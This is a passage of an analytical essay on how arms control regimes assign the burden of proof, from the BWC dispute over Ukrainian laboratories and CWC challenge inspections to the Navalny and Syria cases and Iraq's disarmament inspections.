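Russia also failed because it brought no new evidence. Lentzos found that its dossier contained the same information it had given the parties in Geneva. Zanders concludes from the explanations of vote that a state whose case has failed in one forum should bring substantial additional evidence to the next. That expectation was reasonable in 2022, when dozens of governments had already studied the material and rejected it. As a general rule it could be unfair, because an accused state can always prevent a consensus in Geneva. A sound accusation might therefore also end there without consensus, and the accuser might have no more evidence to offer. The Council would do better to ask how many disinterested governments found the evidence convincing.

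The draft needed nine votes, so the abstentions alone were enough to defeat it. Zanders reports that the ten abstaining members had agreed beforehand to abstain so as not to show divisions. The Council's president announced that the draft had failed for lack of votes, without mentioning a veto. This led Zanders to think that the Council had treated the matter as procedural, and vetoes don't apply to procedural decisions. If that interpretation held, nine members could open an investigation of a permanent member over its objection. But lawyers for at least one permanent member considered the draft substantive, and the question is still open.

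### The accusation after the vote

The dispute moved to the BWC's ninth review conference, which opened on 28 November 2022. Ward announced there that the United States considered the consultation "completed and closed". Russia refused to let the final document mention the outcomes of the Geneva meeting and the Council vote, and other governments blocked the wording that Russia wanted on Articles V and VI. The conference ended without the usual article-by-article review of the treaty, and the parties barely managed to agree on a programme of work up to the next review conference, due in 2027.

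That announcement protected the United States from endless questioning, but Russia could present it as a refusal to answer. In April 2023 a Russian parliamentary commission published a report on the laboratories. In August, at a meeting of the new working group on strengthening the BWC, Russia argued that its questions were still pending because the Geneva meeting had reached no consensus. The chair replied that the subject was not on the agenda, so Russia submitted the questions as a working paper. The next day it added that a state may start Article V proceedings any number of times, and that it might resume them if it found new evidence. The United States repeated in December that it would not engage further. A year later the Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) was still citing the parliamentary report and what it called its legitimate concerns.

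In 2026 the American position became less consistent. In January the Trump administration decided to leave the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, an intergovernmental body that funds civilian research by former weapons scientists. Russia had long accused the centre of supporting biological weapons, and the Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, described Russian state media as ecstatic. In June Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, released records on American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program*, 2026). She argued that the documents vindicated concerns others had dismissed as misinformation (Fox News, *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified data on US-funded foreign biolabs*).

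The records give limited support to Russia's claim that the BWC was breached. American officials had acknowledged the funding for years, and a laboratory that monitors dangerous diseases will usually hold some of the pathogens. Gabbard's office highlighted a warning that one Ukrainian laboratory probably held dangerous pathogens and was vulnerable to Russian attack or seizure, which is a safety concern. According to IntelliNews' *Gabbard's overseas biolab probe revives debate over US-funded research in Ukraine*, she said she wanted to find research that could threaten public health without proper supervision. Poor supervision could be a serious failing without amounting to a weapons programme. Still, the US government had called the accusation disinformation and was now accusing its own former officials of a lack of transparency. Russia could present that as the new evidence it had talked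 about in 2023.

### The working group on compliance

Governments disagreed about Russia's evidence, but many agreed that the treaty needed a binding verification protocol. India and Brazil called for one in their explanations of vote, and the eight governments behind the joint statement also wanted one. An inspectorate could have counted the tubes in Odesa and asked the institute what they were for. Its findings would probably not have persuaded Russia, which had already dismissed the UN's statements, but they would have given undecided governments better evidence than the two sides' conflicting papers.

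Designing such a system fell to the working group, which the 2022 review conference had created despite the dispute. Its mandate, reproduced in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), requires it to adopt its report by consensus. The report then goes to the tenth review conference, or to an earlier special conference if the parties request one. The group had a draft by October 2025. Because of the consensus rule, Russia and the United States would both have to accept any clause on how much evidence is needed to open an investigation, or on when an accused state has answered enough.

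## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention divide the burden?

The CWC already has the kind of rules that the BWC's working group is still debating. Governments must declare and account for many dangerous chemicals every year, whether or not anyone suspects them of a violation. If a suspicion arises, the treaty sets deadlines for an answer and allows inspections that the accused state has no right to refuse.

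### Duties that come before any accusation

*Fundamental Provisions*, a guide by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, explains that the treaty's drafters sorted chemicals into three schedules by how poisonous they are, whether armies had used them and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no civilian use. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks. Factories make Schedule 3 chemicals such as phosgene in bulk, mostly for plastics.

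The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to requiring affirmative justification in its rules for Schedule 1 chemicals. Under the Verification Annex, a state may hold these chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, in types and quantities "strictly limited to those which can be justified" for such purposes. The holder therefore needs a justification from the start.

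The annex adds fixed limits. A state may not hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total or acquire more than one tonne in a year. It may run one small-scale facility, with reaction vessels of no more than 100 litres each. One other facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, and other facilities may each make up to 10 kilograms a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. The government must declare a new facility at least 180 days before it opens, and each year it must declare its expected production for the following year. It doesn't need the OPCW's approval, but it must commit to an explanation before anyone asks.

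A state that stays under the one-tonne limit can still breach the Convention, because the quantity it holds must also suit its purpose. A state that held 300 kilograms of sarin to test gas masks, for example, could be in breach. The limit is therefore not the safe harbour that the Harvard Sussex Program feared.

For the other chemicals, the duty to declare depends on how much a site handles.

| Chemicals | A site must declare above | Routine inspections above |
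|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 (sarin, VX, ricin) | 100 grams a year for research or medicine; any amount for protection | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2 (thiodiglycol) | 1 tonne a year, or 1 to 100 kilograms for the most toxic | 10 tonnes, or 10 kilograms to 1 tonne for the most toxic |
| Schedule 3 (phosgene) | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes |
| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

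Inspectors then compare a plant's records and equipment with its declaration, and look for signs that it makes Schedule 1 chemicals. The plant has to produce the evidence without anyone having to accuse it. Under a rule like this, the anthrax laboratory that held 60 grams could not have invented a larger need after someone found the surplus.

Verification is much lighter for ordinary industry. The annex limits a state's yearly inspections in the bottom two rows of the table to three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, with a maximum of 20. A country with 300 such sites would receive at most 18 inspections a year, so an average site would wait more than 16 years for a visit. These inspections also cover only declared sites, and a government that wanted to hide a weapons plant would not declare it.

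### Chemicals outside the schedules

The general purpose criterion covers chemicals outside the schedules, but the routine duties mostly do not. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the schedules. When the OPCW's Executive Council, its governing body of 41 states, ordered Syria in 2020 to declare its remaining weapons, it had to specify chlorine "not intended for purposes not prohibited under the Convention". Syria could lawfully have owned a great deal of chlorine, so the order covered only the part it meant to use as a weapon, which an outsider would have struggled to identify.

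Novel poisons raise the same problem. In 2020 the parties added to Schedule 1 some Novichoks, a family of nerve agents developed by Soviet scientists. That August someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a substance that resembled the new entries but was not among them. No state had a routine duty to declare it, but it was still a chemical weapon because no permitted purpose could explain its use on him.

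Where its schedules apply, the CWC requires the holder of a chemical to account for it. Otherwise, the accuser has to raise the matter. The parties can extend the holder's duty to another chemical by adding it to a schedule. In 2021 they instead narrowed one of the permitted purposes.

### Narrowing "law enforcement"

In October 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol of drugs related to fentanyl, a powerful painkiller. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the drugs. Article II of the CWC allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement. The forces were plainly trying to end a hostage crisis, so the operation was hard to fault on a test of intention alone.

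The problem was the dose, because someone who sprays a drug into a building cannot control how much each person inhales, while an anaesthetist adjusts the same drug to one patient and watches the patient's breathing. One can therefore argue that the type of chemical was never consistent with the purpose, however sincere the police were. But a state could always reply that its own mixture or emergency was different, and the accuser would have to argue each case again.

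In December 2021 the annual conference of the CWC's parties adopted an understanding that the aerosolised use of chemicals acting on the central nervous system is inconsistent with the law enforcement purposes the treaty permits. A government that develops a fentanyl grenade can therefore no longer justify it as a police weapon, and an accuser has to show only what the chemical was and how the state meant to deliver it.

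The decision covers aerosols, not injections or darts, and it does not stop hospitals from stocking fentanyl. Its legal force is also open to argument, because the parties adopted it by a vote, over Russia's opposition. In its 2014 whaling judgment, the ICJ declined to treat resolutions passed without Japan's support as an agreement on what the whaling treaty meant. Russia could argue the same about the aerosol decision. Still, a state that ignores the understanding would have to explain itself to the majority that adopted it, which is a weaker position than relying on a vague exception.

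### Ten days to explain

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers disputes about a particular state. One party can ask another directly about anything that causes doubt, and the party asked must reply within 10 days with "information sufficient to answer the doubt or concern raised" and an explanation of how that information resolves the matter. This is more demanding than BWC practice, which only requires the accused to give a specific and timely response.

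The accuser may instead go through the Executive Council. The Council forwards the question within 24 hours, the accused has the same 10 days to reply, and the Council passes on the reply within another 24 hours. If the accuser finds the reply inadequate, it can ask for more. The Council may then have the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, form a group of experts to examine the available information and report the facts. If the accuser is still not satisfied, it can call a special session of the Council. After 60 days without a resolution, it can also request a special session of all the parties.

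At first, the accuser alone decides whether the answer was good enough, as Russia did in Geneva in 2022. But each later round involves more outsiders, and the experts' report gives undecided governments a better basis for judgment than the two sides' diplomatic notes. The procedure can still end without a finding, because under the treaty the two special sessions only "may" recommend measures.

OPCW staff cannot start any of this. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) reminded governments that only they can take decisive action on a credible allegation.

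### The challenge inspection

Any party can also demand an inspection of any place under another party's control, including a military base. The request must include the information behind the suspicion. Under Article IX, states must avoid unfounded requests, but there is no set threshold such as a prima facie case. The Director-General checks only that the request contains what the annex requires.

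The Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, three quarters of all its members vote that the request is "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the treaty. The accuser and the accused cannot vote. The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. If neither the accuser nor the accused sits on the Council, the inspection goes ahead as long as 11 members don't vote to stop it. If both sit on it, nine are enough.

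This reverses the arrangement at the UN Security Council, where abstentions were enough to defeat Russia's 2022 request for an investigation in Ukraine. Under a rule like the CWC's, the same vote would have let the investigation go ahead despite the weak evidence. Some of the ten abstaining governments might have voted no if abstaining had meant consent, but few of them had called the request frivolous. The CWC's drafters preferred to risk some unjustified inspections so that politics would not block the ones that were needed.

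The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. Under the Verification Annex, it must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them inside within 108 hours. Up to five days may therefore pass between the notice and their entry, although they can watch the exits in the meantime.

Inside, the inspected state can protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, through a procedure called managed access. It may:

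- remove sensitive papers and cover displays or equipment;
- let inspectors pick a number of buildings at random instead of opening all of them;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products.

Testing only for scheduled chemicals is a weakness, because it might miss an unlisted nerve agent like the one that poisoned Navalny.

If the inspected state gives less than full access, it has to make every reasonable effort to settle the concern another way. More generally, it has "the right and the obligation to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance". This clause places a heavy burden of production on the state but not quite a burden of proof, since it requires effort rather than success. A state that gives inspectors access to its buildings and records has met the duty even if doubts remain.

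Refusing to help has consequences, though, since the final report must assess how much access and co-operation the state gave. Managed access lets a state protect commercial and military secrets during an inspection, so an outright refusal is stronger evidence against it than it would be under the BWC.

The Council then reviews the report and considers whether anyone broke the treaty, whether the request was within its scope, and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. Decisions of substance need two thirds of the members, or 28 votes. Without that majority, the Council makes no finding against the accused state, and that state's work continues. Article IX sets no standard of proof. If the Council finds abuse, it must consider whether the accuser should pay some of the inspection's cost. That is a small penalty for a rich state, but every accuser knows that the Council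 will also examine its conduct.

### Why nobody has used it

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that none took place between 1997 and July 2025, nor did any inspection of alleged use under the treaty's formal procedure. The main disputes since then, over Syria's old stocks and Navalny's death, have gone through agreed visits and diplomatic letters.

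States have had suspicions that could have led to a challenge inspection. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, discussed requesting one after an attack on the town of Douma killed 43 people in April 2018. In Russia's case, Meier and Kelle (2021) reported doubts that even such an intrusive inspection would expose illicit work. They also feared that Russia would retaliate with demands of its own or threaten to leave the treaty.

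An inspection that found nothing would hurt the accuser. Suppose a government is 70 per cent sure that a rival has a hidden programme, and that an inspection with five days' delay would find it only 30 per cent of the time. A clean report should reduce the government's confidence only to about 62 per cent. But the accused would now have an official report in its favour, and most of the world would remember that inspectors found nothing. An accuser with good intelligence may also prefer not to reveal it in an inspection request.

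States can also take the gentler step of asking the OPCW for help with a particular incident. They have done so for incidents in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, and the requesting state was usually the one where a victim fell ill. Such a mission can identify the poison without accusing anyone, but it doesn't give inspectors access to the laboratory that may have made it.

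Some of the practical preparation is missing too. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 parties had not named the airport or other entry point that inspectors should use, and 107 had supplied no radio frequencies. These gaps would matter a great deal in an inspection with 12 hours' notice. After 28 years without a request, the first would also look extraordinarily hostile, which gives governments another reason not to make one.

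### Questions to Russia about Navalny

Navalny fell ill on a flight within Russia on 20 August 2020. Doctors in Omsk treated him for two days before he went to a hospital in Berlin, where German military scientists identified a Novichok. At Germany's request the OPCW took its own samples, and its designated laboratories confirmed the result. On 1 October Russia also asked for OPCW help, but Russia and the OPCW could not agree on terms. Russia wanted OPCW experts and Russian specialists to examine the remaining samples together at a laboratory in St Petersburg.

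A year later, 45 states used the 10-day procedure. They complained that Russia had offered no credible explanation and had announced no investigation (Quinn 2021, *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*). They asked what Russia had done and found, what it planned next and where its talks with the OPCW stood.

Meier and Kelle note that the 45 states framed the matter as a possible failure under Article VII, which obliges states to enforce the ban at home. Their questions did not accuse Russia of poisoning anyone. As in the Corfu Channel case, the lesser charge suited the evidence, since Russia controlled the hotel, the airport and the police files, and could have shown what its investigators had done. Critics thought the charge far too mild. *Putting chemical weapons questions to Russia backfired* (The Hill, 2021) called the questions weak and the effort an "academic exercise".

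Russia answered in two days with about 235 pages of correspondence, press articles and German parliamentary papers, along with its own questions to Germany, France, Sweden and Britain. Germany replied that the documents contained no answers. France replied that investigating was above all Russia's job, because the crime had been committed there against a Russian citizen (quoted in Meduza, *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia's questions about Navalny's poisoning*, 2021).

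The Russian Federation's *Request for Circulation of a Document at the Ninety-Eighth Session* (2021) then dismissed the four replies as "bereft of substance". Its strongest complaint was that the other governments would not give Russia the exact formula of the poison, which Germany had insisted on removing from the OPCW's published report. Keeping the formula of an unlisted nerve agent out of a public report is sensible, but refusing it to a country's police is harder to defend, unless that country is the main suspect, as Russia was. Britain pointed out that Russian doctors had had Navalny in their care and could have taken the same samples. Russia maintained that the Omsk samples showed no poison.

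Both sides invoked the same clause, and each said the other had failed to meet it. Everyone replied within the required 10 days, but the replies settled nothing. Either side could then have gone to the Council and its group of experts, which would have put the formula and the Omsk results before people outside the dispute. Instead, 55 states issued a joint statement at the conference that opened in November, according to The Trench.

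Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their laboratories had found the toxin epibatidine in samples from his body. Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and the Netherlands* (2026) argues by inference, much as Britain did over the mines. The toxin comes from South American frogs and does not occur naturally in Russia, and Navalny was in the state's custody, so Russia had the means, motive and opportunity. The case for poisoning is strong if the laboratory results are right. This time the results came from the accusing governments' own laboratories, so they would carry more weight if laboratories in the OPCW's network reproduced them.

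The five governments wrote to the Director-General. Russia's representative at the OPCW replied that toxins fall only under the BWC, according to Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*. That argument is weak, because the CWC covers toxic chemicals whatever their origin, and Schedule 1 lists two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. Its appeal to Russia is that it would move the dispute to the BWC, which has no inspectors. FDD (2026), an American think tank critical of Russia, complained that Moscow had faced no meaningful penalty at the OPCW.

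### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the CWC in September 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It had to declare all its chemical weapons, and OPCW staff then checked the declaration against samples, documents and interviews. They verified the destruction of every declared chemical and all 27 declared production sites. But the declaration was inconsistent, and Syria had amended it 17 times by 2021, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021).

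OPCW staff never had to prove where a hidden stock was. They recorded each inconsistency in Syria's declaration as an open issue, 26 in all, and reported year after year that they could not consider the declaration accurate and complete. Syria had to explain each issue, which stayed open until it did. An innocent state with bad records might also leave some questions unanswered, so the gaps alone did not prove a violation. The OPCW's investigators also attributed sarin attacks in March 2017 to the government of Bashar al-Assad. To have used sarin then, Syria must have hidden some when it was supposed to give up its whole stock in 2014, or made more afterward.

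In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and sites behind those attacks and to resolve the open issues. Syria did neither. In April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time the OPCW had imposed that sanction on a member. Syria's failure to answer was enough for the parties to act without proof of exactly what it was hiding. But they also had findings that chemical weapons had been used, and flawed declarations alone probably would not have won enough support for the suspension.

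After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that Syria had declared 26 locations, but the staff had information on more than 100 others that might have had a role in the programme. By late May 2026 they had visited more than 20 locations, interviewed former weapons experts and received dozens of boxes of documents. Samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents. In May, a team found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at several undeclared locations. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that the bombs matched those used in the 2017 attacks and the rockets matched those used near Damascus in 2013.

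The staff had been right not to accept Syria's declaration. Because Syria had a duty to explain it, the case stayed open for more than a decade and Syria lost its vote. But the staff's doubts did not lead them to the bombs, which stayed where they were until the government changed. Even then, 19 of the 26 issues remained open.

Missing evidence was not always a sign of bad faith. Syria's new authorities co-operated with the OPCW and helped to uncover undeclared items at a military base. The OPCW asked them to safeguard the items until a visit was safe, but by the time of the visit, in January 2026, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared. The Syrian army opened an investigation.

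In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, and in early November they identified what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency. Russia, Assad's old ally, had treated unanswered questions as proof in the Ukrainian case, but its UN ambassador demanded "clear, verifiable evidence" for the OPCW's findings against the former Syrian government, according to The National's *Syria breaks with Assad era as it begins destroying chemical weapon materials* (2026).

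Syria got its vote back on 9 July 2026. Under the 2021 decision, its rights were to return only when the Director-General reported that it had met all of the Council's demands, and as of late May it had met none. But the conference had agreed in November 2025 to let the Council take progress into account, and the Council rewarded what Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) describes as "constructive engagement". The strict condition made sense for a government that was hiding weapons, but keeping it for the successor government would have punished the people who were opening the sites. Some of the 19 issues may never close, because the new authorities can only hand over the records and witnesses they manage to find.

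## What happened when Iraq had to prove it had disarmed?

Syria lost its vote at the OPCW partly because it could not explain the gaps in its declaration. From 1991 to 2003, the UN Security Council similarly required Iraq to show that it had given up its banned weapons, and kept the country under sanctions while doubts remained. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, arguing that Iraq had failed to disarm, but they found no stockpiles.

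### The duty the Security Council imposed

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. The UN Security Council set the ceasefire terms in *Resolution 687* (1991). Iraq had to let international inspectors supervise the destruction of all its chemical and biological weapons and agents, and of its longer-range missiles. It had 15 days to declare what it held and where. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would check the declaration.

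The Council also made continued sanctions the default. The ban on Iraqi exports would end only "upon Council agreement" that Iraq had done everything required. Any permanent member could veto that agreement, so an unresolved doubt was enough to keep the ban in place. Under the BWC, by contrast, an accused laboratory keeps working while states argue.

In August 1998 Iraq tried to reverse the burden of proof by insisting that UNSCOM either demonstrate that Iraq still had banned items or declare that it had complied. UNSCOM's *Letter Dated 27 January 1999* (1999) rejected this because Iraq controlled "access to the most fundamental information", so a serious error was likely if the inspectors had to prove the case. The ICJ had a similar concern in the case over Albania's mined waters, but it only relaxed the requirements for Britain's evidence and did not shift the burden of proof.

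The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. Inspections resumed in November 2002 under a new commission, UNMOVIC, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, after the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1441* (2002). The resolution held that Iraq was already in "material breach" of its obligations, gave it "a final opportunity to comply", and allowed it 30 days to produce a complete declaration. "False statements or omissions" in the declaration and a failure to co-operate fully would be a further material breach.

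A lawyer could read that "and" as requiring both failures. On 7 December 2002, the day Iraq submitted its declaration, the US Justice Department concluded in *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002) that either a false statement or an omission would be enough by itself. On that reading, Iraq could commit a grave violation by submitting a false or incomplete declaration even if it had no weapons left. But the resolution set no penalty. The Council was to meet and consider any report of a breach, and the text only recalled its earlier warnings of "serious consequences".

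### Estimating anthrax from its food

Bacteria grow in a nutrient broth, and manufacturers sell the ingredients, called growth media, to hospitals and vaccine makers. Iraq had imported about 43 tonnes of growth media. Inspectors couldn't measure anthrax that Iraq said it had destroyed, so they used the amount of missing media and the capacity of Iraq's fermenters to estimate how much it could have made. UNMOVIC's working document *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (6 March 2003) gives the estimates.

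| Basis of the figure | Total anthrax produced, in litres |
|---|---|
| Iraq's declaration | 8,445 |
| UNSCOM, from missing growth media | 15,000 to 25,000 |
| UNSCOM, from fermenter capacity | 22,000 to 39,000 |
| UNMOVIC, from several kinds of evidence | Iraq's figure plus about 7,000 |

UNSCOM's estimates were upper limits on what Iraq could have produced. The estimate based on growth media assumed that Iraq had made anthrax with the missing media, though it might have lost them, let them spoil or used them without keeping a record.

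UNMOVIC had better reasons for thinking the declaration was too low. It had information, from a source it did not publish, that Iraq's weapons and tanks had held 7,000 litres more biological agent than Iraq admitted. UNSCOM had also found traces of anthrax in equipment at a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant where Iraq said it had never made any. Iraq had also been converting aircraft fuel tanks to spray anthrax, which would have needed more than 24,000 litres, yet it claimed to have stopped production at the end of 1990 with only about 3,400 litres left. UNMOVIC calculated that the available fermenters could have made the extra 7,000 litres in the first two weeks of January 1991, before the war began.

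Some records supported Iraq's account. An annual report from Al Hakam, its main biological weapons plant, confirmed production of 8,425 litres in 1990, and inspectors considered the report genuine. Inspectors had no such report for 1989 or 1991. Iraq said it had destroyed all its documents on biological weapons together with the weapons.

Iraq also said it had destroyed the leftover anthrax at Al Hakam in July and August 1991. UNSCOM found live anthrax at the dumping site but could not tell how much Iraq had poured out, or when. UNMOVIC thought Iraq's account improbable, because Iraq had probably moved the anthrax away from Al Hakam before the bombing and was unlikely to have brought it back when it was expecting inspectors at any time. UNMOVIC concluded that there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had escaped destruction and might still exist.

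Accounting for the growth media could not settle the matter. Making 7,000 litres of anthrax would have taken only 140 kilograms of yeast extract, the ingredient that mattered most, and Iraq said that 167 kilograms had been lost or stolen. Inspectors could balance the overall account of 43 tonnes of media only to within a few per cent, and one per cent is 430 kilograms. UNMOVIC accepted that more questions about yeast extract were unlikely to make the figures more precise and were therefore "unwarranted". But its list of things Iraq could do to resolve the anthrax issue still included explaining the missing growth media.

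### How "unaccounted for" became "still held"

Material is unaccounted for when the records do not show what happened to it. It is retained when the state still has it. The difference is easier to see as a sum:

unaccounted for = retained + destroyed without proof + used or lost without a record + errors in the count

The total on the left can be very large while the amount retained is zero.

Blix usually distinguished between a lack of proof that Iraq had destroyed its weapons and proof that it still had them. In *An Update on Inspection* (2003), his briefing to the Council on 27 January, he said that Iraq had "no convincing evidence" for the destruction of its anthrax. He saw strong indications that Iraq had made more than it declared and had kept some after the supposed destruction date. This anthrax, he said, "might still exist". He also reported that Iraq's declaration omitted 650 kilograms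 of growth media, enough for about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. Iraq had resubmitted an old document without the page that listed the media and had renumbered the remaining pages. In February, according to UNMOVIC, Iraq admitted importing the media and said it had counted them among its losses.

Iraqi officials had asked for the benefit of the doubt. Blix replied that UNMOVIC presumed neither that Iraq had banned weapons nor that it did not, because "presumptions do not solve the problem". He was more explicit about 1,000 tonnes of unaccounted-for chemical agent in his *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, warning that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist". Three weeks later, his own staff expressed a "strong presumption" about the anthrax, which made that warning harder to follow, although the working document still said only that the anthrax "may"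 exist.

American leaders were much less careful. In October 2002 President Bush said inspectors had concluded that Iraq had probably made two to four times as much biological agent as it admitted, and called this "a massive stockpile" that nobody had accounted for. He was treating an estimate of what Iraq might have produced before 1991 as a stockpile that still existed. On 26 January 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell demanded proof that Iraq had got rid of its anthrax and botulinum toxin, and spoke of "tens of thousands of liters" as a known fact (quoted by MERIP, which publishes research on the Middle East). Iraq had admitted making about 19,000 litres of botulinum toxin, but UNMOVIC judged that any left from 1991 would no longer be active. Only the higher estimates for anthrax reached tens of thousands of litres.

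The United States and Britain then drafted a second resolution, published by CBS News, which described Iraq's declaration as containing false statements and omissions. On 7 March Blix estimated that the remaining disarmament tasks would not take "years, nor weeks, but months" (*Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, 2003). The two governments withdrew the draft for lack of support, and the invasion began on 20 March. The unexplained anthrax was only part of the case for invading, since intelligence agencies also believed that Iraq had restarted its programmes.

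### What investigators found afterwards

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, published its main findings in 2004. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and found only a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions. Iraq appeared to have destroyed its undeclared biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and probably the remaining bulk agent too. The group found no direct evidence of plans for a new biological weapons programme after 1996, but found that Iraq had kept some seed stocks of microbes. It judged that Saddam Hussein had wanted to rebuild his weapons capability once the sanctions ended.

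Iraqi scientists told the group that in 1991 they had deactivated some of the missing anthrax and dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces, and had never dared to tell the regime. If so, UNMOVIC was right to doubt that all the anthrax had been dumped at Al Hakam, but the false account hid an embarrassing act of destruction. A lie about where a weapon went is good evidence that someone is hiding something, but not necessarily that they still have the weapon.

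Even the Survey Group, which could search an occupied country and question captured officials, couldn't document that Iraq had destroyed all of its bulk agent. It concluded only that Iraq had probably done so.

### Why Iraq could not prove it

Iraq had to prove both that it had destroyed particular stocks in 1991 and that nothing remained anywhere in the country. Records and witnesses can establish that stocks were destroyed, but no amount of searching could have completely established that nothing remained. In 1999 a panel led by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim accepted that "some uncertainty is inevitable" in any attempt to prove the absence of things that are easy to hide (UN Security Council, *Letter Dated 27 March 1999*, 1999). The panel added that how much uncertainty to tolerate was a policy judgement.

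Iraq had made it very difficult to show how much it had destroyed. Resolution 687 required it to destroy its weapons under supervision, but it did much of the work secretly and without reliable records, so it lost the best evidence that it had disarmed. In February 2003 it proposed using advanced technology to measure the anthrax poured into the ground years earlier, but Blix's experts doubted that anyone could do this. Even a perfect measurement would have shown only how much Iraq had destroyed, and inspectors would still have needed to know how much it had made.

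Iraq's earlier lies made its true statements almost useless as evidence. Until 1995 it denied having had an offensive biological weapons programme. UNSCOM had accepted some of Iraq's declarations at face value and had to revise the positive conclusions it had based on them. Iraq had also repeatedly said that documents no longer existed, but then inspectors found them or Iraq produced them. By 2002 Iraq would have said that its anthrax and records were gone whether or not it was still hiding anthrax.

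New evidence could make Iraq's position worse. The figure of 1,000 tonnes of missing chemical agent came from an air force document that an inspector had found in 1998 and Iraqi officials had taken from her. When Iraq finally handed over the document, it showed that the air force had dropped 13,000 chemical bombs in the war with Iran, not the 19,500 Iraq had declared. By co-operating, Iraq left itself with 6,500 more bombs to explain. Resolution 1441 also discouraged candour, because correcting the December declaration meant admitting to a false statement or omission.

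The Council had tried to protect Iraq from endless demands by requiring the inspectors to define Iraq's remaining tasks precisely. UNMOVIC's working document listed what Iraq could do on each issue, but said that it was often hard to describe every acceptable answer in advance. Blix offered the document to Council members on 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion.

### Why the inspectors put the burden on Iraq

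The strongest argument for placing the burden of proof on Iraq is that it had been hiding a biological weapons programme. For years, Al Hakam passed as a civilian plant. If UNSCOM had been obliged to find a weapon or end its investigation, the plant might have survived. UNSCOM kept asking questions until, by early 1995, it had overwhelming evidence, and on 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents on a large scale. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of Al Hakam the following year.

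Growth media helped to expose Iraq's biological weapons programme. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* describes how inspectors found 22 of the 42 tonnes that Iraq was then known to have imported, still unused. The other 20 tonnes were unaccounted for, far more than any plausible counting error. By 2003 inspectors were applying the same method to a possible 140 kilograms of yeast extract, an amount so small that the result depended on the error in the count.

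The burden of proof was only part of the reason Iraq made these disclosures. Iraq still denied having filled any weapons with biological agents until Hussein Kamal, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected in August 1995. Iraq then admitted more and handed over boxes of documents that had been on his chicken farm. Inspectors could press Iraq because they had their own evidence, and the defection made it harder for Iraq to keep lying.

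South Africa shows that a state can sometimes prove it has disarmed. It had decided for itself to give up its nuclear weapons and, as Blix told the Council, won the world's confidence through two years of wholehearted co-operation with inspectors. Iraq could have done something similar in 1991, when it still had its weapons, staff and records. In 2003 it could not, largely because of its own conduct. That conduct is a reason to distrust Iraq's account, but it doesn't show that the anthrax existed.

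### Living with a gap that nobody can close

UNMOVIC suggested that stronger monitoring could compensate for issues that proved impossible to resolve, which gave inspectors an option besides accepting Iraq's word or treating gaps in its account as proof of hidden weapons. The Amorim panel had similarly said that the fewer questions Iraq answered, the more intrusive the monitoring would have to be. Under this approach, the unexplained anthrax would have led to more inspections of fermenters, laboratories and imports, whether or not Iraq could prove what had happened in 1991.

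Monitoring would not have found every hidden container of old anthrax, but it would have been better at detecting new production, which needs equipment, supplies and staff. Monitoring needed Iraq's co-operation, which Iraq had withdrawn in 1998. Blix thought that strong outside pressure might well explain the easier access in 2002 and 2003. Any government that preferred monitoring to war would have had to keep up that pressure for years.

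## Who proves that an exception applies in trade law?

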